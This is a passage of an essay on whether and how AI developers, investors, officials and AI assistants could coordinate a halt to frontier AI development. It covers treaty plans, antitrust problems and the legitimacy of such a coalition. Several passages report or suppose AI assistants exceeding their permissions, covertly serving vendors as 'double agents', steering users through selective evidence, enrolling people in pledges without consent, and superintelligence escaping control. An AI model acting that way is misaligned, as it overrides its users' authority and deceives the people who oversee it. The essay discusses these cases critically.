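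A first-day copy of the list, preserved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers. Nearly a quarter of them (267) withheld their names, even though their own chief executives were willing to support the letter. Some may value their privacy, but we would also expect this if people were waiting for others to join them before taking a risk.

Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world would need to slow AI development at some point, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Both companies could agree easily because the letter committed them to little. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works on strategy at OpenAI, as saying that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much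 faster than even today's rate". A few signers went further, including Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, who thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter much too soft. He compared AI to a bridge that experts gave at least a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and argued that nobody would begin a statement about such a bridge by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz replies that blunter wording would have lost signatures. He is probably right, but that makes the number of signatures weak evidence of support for a halt.

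In early September, people inside AI companies began asking outsiders to restrain the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company but said that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

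Then, on 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed him that day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts the whole sequence at nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, did not join them. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both thought each company should set its own pace.

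On 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for binding limits, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sums up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

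Anthropic did take some steps alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Such delays are a real disadvantage in a close race, but they fall far short of a halt.

### Could a few people simply agree?

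Some people have long doubted that coordination is the hard part of halting AI. They argue that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who have each warned that AI could be catastrophic, haven't stopped because they don't really want to. On this view, the four are so rich, clever and well connected that if they met and decided to stop, they could surely persuade whoever else they needed, calling Xi Jinping if necessary, and work out how to check on each other.

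The nine hours in September support part of this argument. By posting on social media, the real executives established in a day the common knowledge that Anna and Boris lacked in the example, and they didn't need assistants to learn each other's views. If ignorance of those views had been the main obstacle, a halt should have become much easier after that Saturday.

But they had agreed on slower development, not a halt. Altman said that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Both may be more worried in private, but judging by their public statements, an assistant that served either of them faithfully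 would not be arranging a halt at present.

Rivalry still explains a good deal. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90. This gap suggests, but does not show, that Anthropic would accept a longer delay only if its competitors had to accept it too. Anthropic may also have started with a shorter period because the practice was untested.

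Executives depend on boards and investors, and they may also be too confident in themselves. Say Boris believes that a rival's superintelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping control and his own only 30 per cent. If he has an even chance of winning the race, he would put the risk at 60 per cent if he races and 90 per cent if he alone stops. So he races and thinks of it as a safety measure. He should still prefer a halt that binds everyone, unless he values winning enough to accept a 60 per cent risk or doubts that the halt would hold.

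An executive could help show whether unwillingness or rivalry is preventing a halt by publishing a conditional pledge with a date. For example, the company might promise to cancel its next training run on 1 March if four named competitors do the same and admit inspectors. Refusing to publish any such terms would suggest that the executive doesn't want a halt. If the executive published terms and no competitor accepted them, the competitors would seem to be the obstacle. According to Berkowitz and Huamani, the September statements named no training run that anyone would cancel.

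Lawyers might advise against publishing it because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter mentioned this difficulty. The executives would therefore probably want a government's permission, and they would certainly need a government to deal with a competitor that refused. Meta could continue even if all four stopped.

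### What a halt would have to include

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had understood the danger and taken precautions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or the law. The Hugging Face incident was close to the kind of event the scheme was meant for. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, but its competitors had no obligation to do the same.

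*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is the most detailed plan for a longer halt. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) published it in the proceedings of its 2026 conference. The plan first uses the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to define what has to stop.

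| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low enough to forbid anyone to train an equal of DeepSeek-R1 in the same way. That Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a rented chip performs 500 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, a run at the limit costs about $1.7 million, so the rule would stop many small companies as well as the largest ones. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

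Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. The plan would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would take a long time to do much harm. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the few factories that can make them.

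A limit on computing power isn't enough if AI methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After four years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what takes 81 times as much computing power today, and 16 chips could do the work of about 1,300. The estimate predates much of the recent automation of AI research, so it may be too low. The plan therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make the ban easier to police. Enforcing it would also mean interviewing scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

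The halt would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions include a broad consensus that alignment methods work, a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, strong protection against misuse, and a single development project under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues think meeting such conditions could take decades.

Coalition members would keep their assistants during a halt, but would have to enforce it for years without much better ones. Gwern's guardian angels would complicate inspections because they never stop training. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use, and a data centre running a million guardian angels would be doing both at once.

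### Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose that the United States and China lead the agreement from the start, independently verify each other's compliance and use their joint influence to bring in everyone else.

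Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's. How much that limit matters depends on how long the safety work will take. If a year of careful work is enough to make superintelligence safe, a slowdown within that lead might be nearly long enough. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks the work will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

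The American government has shown little interest in pausing first. "We can't pause," the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause". The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to limit training. The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Its leading scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic AI, and Xi has said that AI must be "secure and controllable". But Berkowitz found no sign in September that anyone in China was having the same change of heart as the American executives.

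In Congress, proposals range from new testing rules to Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. None had become law by early December. Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block a training run. That power would be the most useful for a halt, because officials could apply it to a company that had not joined any coalition.

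The American government can already keep a finished model off the market at short notice. In the summer of 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Stopping companies from training a model in private is harder, and a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone released it.

There may not be much time to build these powers. Amodei warned in September that AI agents could take over the whole internet in as little as six months. By the end of November, nearly half of that time had passed without a new law. An assistant can draft a treaty in an afternoon, but legislatures would still need months to debate it, and inspectors would still need months to find the chips.

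### What each group could do

Stopping AI development would take several kinds of power, and no group has all of them.

| Group | What it can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Reward politicians who support a halt | Few put AI first, and many trust neither party on it |
| Staff | Refuse to train the next model | Other companies would carry on |
| Investors | Withhold money or replace managers | They profit from growth |
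| Executives | Cancel training and offer terms to rivals | They depend on boards and investors |
| Officials | Inspect, forbid and negotiate with China | They fear falling behind |

PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, wants a binding treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. It thinks politicians already hear convincing arguments but have no reason to act on them unless voters organise. A member of the European Parliament told its organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support. PauseAI argues that a pause requires a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major governments, a treaty ready to sign and an organisation that can turn a sudden crisis into action. It offers to supply the mandate and the organisation, and to help build the political will.

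PauseAI has so far worked on a very small scale. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and the London protest it calls the largest ever on AI safety drew 300 people. The July letter had four times as many signers, and two leading companies replied publicly almost at once, which seems to support the commenter's focus on key people. But the signers asked for much less than a pause, and a minister who privately wants one may still need voters' support. Critics also worry that a mass movement would drift into general hostility to AI, or that skilled lobbyists would take it over. PauseAI answers that it keeps to one clear demand and can withdraw its name from any chapter that abandons that demand.

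Assistants may be less useful to voters than they appear. Politicians take letters seriously partly because each one shows that somebody cared enough to spend time on it. A million letters sent overnight by assistants would not show this. OpenAI's rules against lobbying would also hinder such a campaign. An assistant could probably help more by finding the nearest public meeting and persuading its user to go.

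Staff have more power per person, since few people can do their work. Coxon's resignation won't stop Anthropic, but the resignations of 500 researchers might. An assistant could collect confidential promises to leave that take effect only when enough colleagues have made them. However, according to the figures from July, Anthropic's staff signed the letter at about five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. If staff resigned in the same proportions, they would most damage the company with the largest share of worried employees and leave the others ahead. The promises should therefore take effect only when enough people at each of the leading companies have made them.

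Investors might object to a slowdown less than executives fear. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay and waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have expected that a speed limit would hold back Anthropic's rivals. But many people own shares in several AI companies through a pension or an index fund. They gain little when one company beats another, and they share the danger if the race goes wrong. Few of them know how the fund votes their shares, but an assistant could tell them and help them instruct the fund. A full halt would still cost them money, so they would need to be convinced that avoiding the danger was worth the loss.

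Executives have already shown that they can find each other, but they lack precise terms. Assistants could work through the possible combinations of companies, dates and inspections before anyone made a public offer. Officials may benefit most from technical help. An assistant could estimate how many chips a proposed inspection scheme would miss, or find a limit that both governments preferred to no agreement. A Chinese negotiator is unlikely to trust an American company's assistant with this work, and an American negotiator is unlikely to trust a Chinese one, so each side would need its own assistant and would have to check the other's calculations.

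### Objections to halting

Many people think a halt would be a mistake even if the right people could arrange it. The simplest reason is that AI could do a great deal of good. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a five-year halt would result in 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A superintelligence that killed all eight billion people would kill 160 times as many, so the halt would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of that by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and a halt would need to remove only about a sixteenth of that. This calculation depends heavily on the 10 million figure, which is invented, and it assumes that a halt would make people safer.

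*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* recounts a conversation with antra, a pseudonymous contributor at Anima Labs, that left the writer, a supporter of a pause, more wary of one. Antra mainly worries about cheating, because a secret AI can start earning money or giving advice at once, whereas a secret nuclear weapon deters nobody until its owner reveals it. Antra expects that no ban on training would last more than three or four years, and that the threat of a ban would scatter chips and researchers to places inspectors can't see.

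Scher and colleagues also take cheating seriously, so they would track old chips as well as new ones and restrict research. They think even a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about what happens when a halt breaks down. If the cheater is only slightly ahead, the world has still gained several years of safety research, but if the cheater is far ahead and careless, the halt may have given the worst candidate control of the future.

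Regulation could also benefit the companies it is meant to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says that Amodei's proposed rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't. A simple ban on large training runs would avoid that problem, but the current leaders would keep selling the strongest models while no newcomer could legally train a competitor. Companies might also win an exemption for their own "safety" research and use it to keep building. A treaty could reduce these advantages by requiring the leaders to license their models to others and by letting inspectors from rival countries examine all exempted work.

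Antra thinks governments would design any halt badly, and that politics would make it almost impossible to end one. Antra asks who would take the bet if good and bad regulation were equally likely. The supporter replied that a serious accident would bring regulation anyway, so people should prepare a good version in advance. This is the strongest argument for the July letter's modest request. But a halt would still be hard to end, because researchers would have to show that their methods would work on a superintelligence while the treaty forbade them to build one, and a cautious government could always ask for more evidence. A fixed end date would solve this problem, but it would let every company prepare for a new race on that day.

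A treaty that lets governments track chips and question scientists would also give them powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without the treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. The comparison is fair only if they are right that superintelligence is close and that somebody could control it. It also doesn't settle whether a small group has the right to impose the treaty (*Would such coordination be legitimate?*).

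The commenter's plan has a timing problem, because its assistants would halt development once it became too dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a halt has to begin before anyone has trained such a model. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, which would require far more intrusive inspections. A coalition would need to choose a measurable warning sign in advance, such as AI research speeding up by a given amount, and set the threshold so low that the coalition might well stop too early. An executive who has promised to stop at that point will be under the most pressure to explain the sign away when it appears.

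## Would such coordination be legitimate?

A halt to AI development could work as planned and still wrong people. An assistant might have made a promise without an executive's permission. A company might have accepted terms without realising that they favoured a rival. Billions of people who never joined the agreement would also have to live with its effects. Each complaint needs its own answer, because even if every member fully consented, the members would have no right to bind anyone else.

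### What an assistant can promise

Lawyers worked out long ago when one person can make commitments for another. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that an agency relationship requires both the principal and the agent to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The principal's power to end the relationship is an important check on the agent.

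An agent can bind its principal only if it has authority. In Australian law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), that authority can be express, implied or ostensible. Suppose Anna, who runs an AI company, tells a human aide to find out on what terms Boris would stop. The aide has express authority to ask him, and probably implied authority to arrange a call, since that is a reasonable part of the job, but not to sign a pledge. If Anna had told Boris that the aide spoke for her on everything, and Boris had reasonably relied on this, he could argue that the aide had ostensible authority and that Anna must honour a pledge the aide signed. The aide can't create this authority by claiming to have it, because it depends on what Anna said or did. Anna also can't give the aide a power she lacks, such as the power to cancel a large project if only her board may do so.

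These rules don't fit software well. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent agrees to the principal's control, which software doesn't do, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under the common law. Their owners may still be liable. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

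The difficult cases are those in which an assistant does something nobody expected. Principals are not ordinarily liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority. An executive who regretted a pledge could therefore say that the assistant had exceeded its instructions, even if rivals had already stopped training because of the pledge. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes addressing this with a digital credential that lets other people check what an assistant may do and for whom. Anna's credential might allow her assistant to discuss dates and inspections until 31 March but not to sign anything. One LessWrong reader also suggests dividing the work among several assistants, each with something like a limited power of attorney, so that an assistant authorized to shop, for example, can't settle a lawsuit.

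Assistants already exceed their permissions. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026) describes an investor whose assistant sent an email without asking her, and another whose assistant cost him $200 by booking a restaurant table when he had only asked it to find one. A security firm has listed 59 incidents since July 2025, and the median incident took 70 days to come to light. If an assistant made an unauthorised pledge and it took as long to come to light, rivals might suspend their most valuable projects for ten weeks because of it.

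An assistant can also stay within its authority while serving someone other than its user. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, warns of "double agents" that claim to represent a user while working covertly for others, and wants personal AI to operate under duties of care and loyalty. If vendors owed their users these duties, a user could sue a vendor whose assistant had quietly protected the vendor's projects in talks about halting dangerous AI development.

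A user's permission is enough for some acts but not for others. A private citizen can let an assistant sign an ordinary contract or write to a minister, and shareholders often vote by proxy. But constituents chose their legislators, not the legislators' software, to vote on their behalf. Gabriel and colleagues describe two elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care. If one representative's assistant could pressure the other by committing first, they think we might have serious misgivings, especially if both had left the details to their assistants.

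### Advice and civic judgment

An assistant can lead its user to a decision without exceeding its permissions. Suppose it finds twelve reports on the danger of AI, shows an executive the seven most alarming and offers to draft a pledge. The executive reads them, sincerely agrees and signs, but the assistant's choice of reports has influenced that decision considerably.

Civil servants also choose which options a minister sees, and people still accept the minister's decisions as valid. But a minister usually has several advisers who disagree, whereas the members of a coalition may all rely on the same few models. A reasonable test is whether users would still sign after learning how the assistant chose what to show them. The assistant could list what it left out, and a model from a different developer could present the best case against the halt.

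People who let AI assistants make political judgments for them may also lose the ability to make their own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that AI could make society more democratic by making it easier to take part in lawmaking, for example by telling people when lawmakers are considering something that affects them. But it adds that we might not want AI to replace human participation completely, even if every system were robustly aligned with its user. One reason is that people work out what they think partly by arguing about it. A citizen who stopped following a subject would soon have no new opinions for an assistant to represent, and would be less able to notice the assistant's mistakes.

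On the other hand, most people already leave most political decisions to someone else, so assistants might more often step in for people who would have abstained than for people who would have thought the issue through themselves. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) considers AI representatives for people who don't vote, and finds that the AI's biases and inconsistencies affected results less under what it calls fair voting methods than under ordinary majority voting.

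*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) is more doubtful. It cites experiments by Mooers and colleagues in which delegating votes worked less well than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain. This can happen even when the delegates are better informed. If nine voters each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. If they delegate their votes to three experts, who each cast three votes and have an independent 65 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 72 per cent of the time. The experts' greater knowledge doesn't make up for the loss of independent opinions. Nine assistants running on three models could have the same problem.

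People also seem to like taking part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) found that people preferred a set of agents representing different perspectives to a single AI, but preferred direct discussion to either. A chief executive deciding whether to sign one pledge is probably less at risk of losing civic judgment than a citizen whose assistant handles all of their politics.

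### Fair terms among the members

Everyone in a coalition can properly consent and still get a bad bargain. Suppose Anna's assistant announces, as a final condition, that her company will join only if inspectors stay out of one of its data centres. Boris may accept because he prefers a flawed halt to none. Gabriel and colleagues say such commitments may be coercive because they narrow the other side's options. They add that both sides might not realise an assistant is to blame, so Boris could lose trust in Anna over a demand she never thought of making.

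A simple test is whether the members would accept the terms without knowing which company they would run. Few would then agree to exempt a single data centre. Members also need to see the whole agreement, including any side deals, because an assistant can hide an exemption in an annex that no human reads. Worried people who have no assistant need a way to take part in the talks. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistant users may come to favour one another simply because they are easier to deal with.

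Freedom to leave is a normal test of whether a group is voluntary, but rivals can't rely on a pledge that any member can leave overnight. A notice period is a reasonable compromise. If a company must give 90 days' notice before it resumes training, and the others may resume the day it does, it can leave without gaining a head start. Members can leave freely before the pledge takes effect, because nobody has given anything up because of it yet.

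### Using one's own power and binding other people

People who never joined a group often have to live with what it does. Whether they accept this depends a good deal on how the group applies pressure.

| Group | How it applies pressure | What makes it acceptable or not |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Members withhold their labour | Members can vote and leave, but threats against people who keep working are wrong |
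| Political party | It seeks public office | Voters can remove it, and it must go when it loses |
| Lobby | It tries to persuade officials | Officials can hear the other side, provided the lobby doesn't hide who it represents |
| Boycott | Members stop buying | Anyone may ignore it, provided it doesn't use threats or lies |
| Cartel | Sellers limit supply or raise prices | Customers pay for it and have no say, so most governments forbid it |

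The commenter's coalition could resemble any of these, depending on who joins it. Researchers who refuse to train a dangerous model act like members of a union or a boycott. They withhold only their own work, and the company can still hire someone else. A chief executive who cancels a training run with the board's support is also using a power she already has, and nobody outside the company has a right to the next model. Neither the researchers nor the executive need a mandate from everyone in the world.

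Participants would need a much better justification for stopping a developer that refused to join. Private citizens have no right to seize its chips. Officials may have the power to close it down, but they hold that power for the public and can't promise it to a private group. The plan can therefore coordinate decisions that "key people" already have the right to make, but any decision that binds everyone else has to be made by institutions that answer to the people it affects.

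Giving everyone an assistant wouldn't solve this problem. If a billion people had excellent assistants but fifty executives and ministers still made the decision, the billion would be better advised but would still have no more authority over it. The wider version of the plan is more legitimate only if it also gives ordinary people some control over the result.

### When rivals agree to slow down

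Executives who agree to slow development look like a cartel whatever their motives, and four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they filed a class action in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies broke the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints of trade, by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want triple damages and an injunction. They argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't allege that the safety fears are fake.

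The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead. Openness therefore makes a coalition easier to sue, though it also helps the public trust it. Holding the talks in secret would lose that trust without making them lawful, and using assistants to hold them probably wouldn't help. An airline can't disown its chatbot's promise of a discount, so a company probably can't disown a deal its assistant made with a rival.

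American courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge others under a "rule of reason", mainly by considering whether the agreement helps or harms competition. Neither approach clearly allows the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument from a society of professional engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and claimed that low bids would endanger the public. Companies could defend shared safety tests more easily than a halt, because tests can lead to better products, while a halt is meant to prevent new ones.

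The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects competition experts' views on whether rivals who slow down for safety need special protection from antitrust law. Although the Chamber lobbies for businesses, most of the experts opposed an exemption. Many wanted official guidance instead, such as a Justice Department letter responding to a particular plan. One thought the engineers' case arguably prevents regulators from trading off competition against other benefits. Another preferred to regulate AI developers directly. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

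The companies have nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" implies that they mainly want to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

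Some suspicion is reasonable, since a halt could protect the leading AI companies. Asking for a law is safer. In the United States, rivals may generally petition the government together for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves. Legislators can hear from customers and smaller competitors before deciding, and the rule binds companies that would never have signed a pledge.

### Counting supporters honestly

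A coalition petitioning for a law will want to show that many people support it, and AI assistants make that support easy to exaggerate. Desai and Riedl imagine someone telling an AI agent to write 100,000 false posts that seem to come from different people and to release them over two weeks, so that public support appears to be growing. Most people would recognise this as fraud. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that unlimited synthetic content could make it impossible to tell citizens' real views from fabricated ones, and argues that AI should help citizens express themselves without speaking for them.

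Support can look larger than it is even if every assistant has a real user. Suppose a minister receives 10,000 letters in favour of a halt. People wrote 600 of them, and read and approved another 2,400 that their assistants had drafted. Assistants sent the other 7,000 under a general instruction to "support AI safety", and the users never saw them. If the minister assumes that 10,000 people asked for a halt, that count is more than three times too high. Low and colleagues worry about this kind of error because AI representatives can distort a collective decision while making participation look broad, and the people they misrepresent may never find out.

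Campaigners reply that charities and companies have sent form letters for decades, and that a busy nurse has as much right to help with a letter as a company with a lobbying department. That is a good argument for drafting letters, but not for hiding how they were written. An honest campaign could report all three figures and count each person once. Politicians would then know that 3,000 people had approved a particular message, and could ask the other 7,000 what they thought.

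### Rule by a self-chosen few

The most basic objection to the plan is that nobody chose its members. A few dozen executives, ministers and investors would decide what counts as "too dangerous" for eight billion people, most of whom live in countries with no major AI company. Many members would also profit from the AI they allowed to keep running. Polls in which Americans favour slower development give the plan only a little legitimacy, because people who want AI to slow down may not accept a particular agreement, and the polls didn't include people in Nigeria or Peru.

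Defenders reply that a small, self-appointed group is already making the decision. A company that builds a system it may not be able to control imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and the public didn't elect its chief executive either. If the project has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 160 million. If consent is the standard, the project violates it much more than a halt does.

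This is a strong reply to a developer who complains about having to stop. But it justifies only stopping the dangerous activity, whereas the commenter also wants assistants to "steer the future". The risk that developers impose doesn't entitle a coalition to decide who may use existing AI or how to divide its profits. It is also a weak reply to a patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover, who never put anyone at risk.

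A passenger who pulls the emergency cord on a train has no mandate from the other passengers. We excuse this if the danger is close, the crew can't act in time and the train can start again afterwards, but we wouldn't excuse the passenger for then taking over the controls and choosing a new destination. By the same standard, a coalition could defend a 90-day halt to AI development more easily than a ten-year one, and would have to let accountable institutions decide what happened next. It would also need evidence that the danger was close, which is hard to get if it has to act before anyone has built a dangerous system.

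### More democratic designs

Kulveit's idea of a state aligned with its citizens builds on an institution that already has a recognised right to impose rules on people who disagree. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that handles a halt badly, and courts can review its orders. Kulveit doesn't describe this state in detail, but it would be wise to strengthen such safeguards while governments still need their citizens' work. A state's authority ends at its borders, so a worldwide halt would still require treaties.

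A commenter on Kulveit's essay proposes a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally capable AI representative with that citizen's values, and the representatives debate under fixed rules. This would stop rich people from buying more political influence with better assistants, but only if the government also banned unregulated use of other AI, which the commenter thinks would be necessary. A ruling party could bias every representative with a single change to the underlying model, so an independent body would have to control the model and publish every change. Software would also have to condense the debate, because if 250 million representatives each wrote 20 words and read everything the others had written, they would read more than a billion billion words in total. Whoever designed that software could decide which arguments anyone noticed.

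Augmented democracy, which Hidalgo introduced in 2018, is a forerunner of Gwern's delegated direct democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) places it between representative and direct democracy because computational agents let people take part more often or in more detail. Gwern would entrust voting to guardian angels and not to ordinary chatbots, because users would rightly expect chatbots to covertly favour their own politics. Suppose a guardian angel votes on 5,000 measures a year and asks its user about the 1 per cent on which it is uncertain. The user would decide 50 and might never hear about the other 4,950, including any on which the guardian angel was confident but wrong.

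Gwern also imagines a "Congress GA", a model of every member of the American Congress that could simulate a debate among them within minutes. This could help a coalition find terms for a halt that Congress might pass. But it couldn't replace the actual vote, because constituents can remove a member who votes badly and would have no such power over a simulation.

The LessWrong suggestion that guardian angels should survey randomly chosen people is more modest, but it may suit a halt better. Participants would not select themselves, and if nearly everyone invited took part, a survey of 1,000 people would usually come within about 3 percentage points of what the whole population would say. The guardian angels could explain the actual terms and likely drawbacks of the halt and answer questions before participants discuss the terms with each other. Whoever writes the survey questions can strongly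 influence the results, so opponents of the halt should help write them. The sample would have no authority to bind anyone, but its approval would be much better evidence of public consent than a few executives' belief that the public agrees with them.

### A halt with 10,000 members

Suppose 7,600 employees of AI companies, 2,000 investors and 400 officials tell their assistants to "reduce the danger from AI". Three weeks later, the assistants announce an agreement. Employees will stop working on models more capable than today's, investors will refuse new money to any company that continues, and officials will deny permits for new data centres. The halt begins once 8,000 people have joined and lasts two years, and an annex exempts one company's "safety research". The press release says that 10,000 leaders demand a halt, although 6,300 members read and approved the terms and assistants enrolled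 the other 3,700 under their general instructions.

The 3,700 members authorised a goal but did not agree to this specific commitment. That objection would not apply if the assistants could only negotiate and every member had to sign personally. The 6,300 approvals would then fall short of the required 8,000, so the halt would not begin until at least 1,700 more people had read the terms and agreed.

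Even a personal signature may result from one-sided advice. To check, the organisers could give half of the people who haven't signed the case against the halt first, and the other half the case for it first. If about the same share of each group signs, the order of the arguments probably isn't deciding whether people sign. If 70 per cent of one group signs and only 40 per cent of the other, the organisers should go back to the people who have already signed. Employees could also meet without their assistants to argue about the terms, which would help with the worry about civic judgment.

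The annex is unfair to every other company. To answer this objection, the organisers would have to publish the full agreement in plain language, offer the same exemption to everyone or to nobody, and let members leave after a notice period.

All 400 officials have to leave the agreement because they have promised to use public powers for a private group, and better consent won't fix that. They can still propose a halt through their offices, hear objections, publish their reasons and accept review by the courts. If 300 of them were among the 6,300 people who approved the terms, the agreement now has 6,000 valid signatures and needs another 2,000. To be honest, a press release would have to give the lower number and not call all the signatories leaders.

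Competition law remains a problem if some of the employees are managers who can commit their companies, or if the investors jointly refuse to fund particular companies. The problem would be much smaller if the managers and investors petitioned openly for a law instead of making those promises. The remaining employees would make promises only about their own work, though they would still need advice about their contracts and the law on strikes. There might be well under 8,000 of them, in which case they would have to recruit more colleagues or accept a lower threshold.

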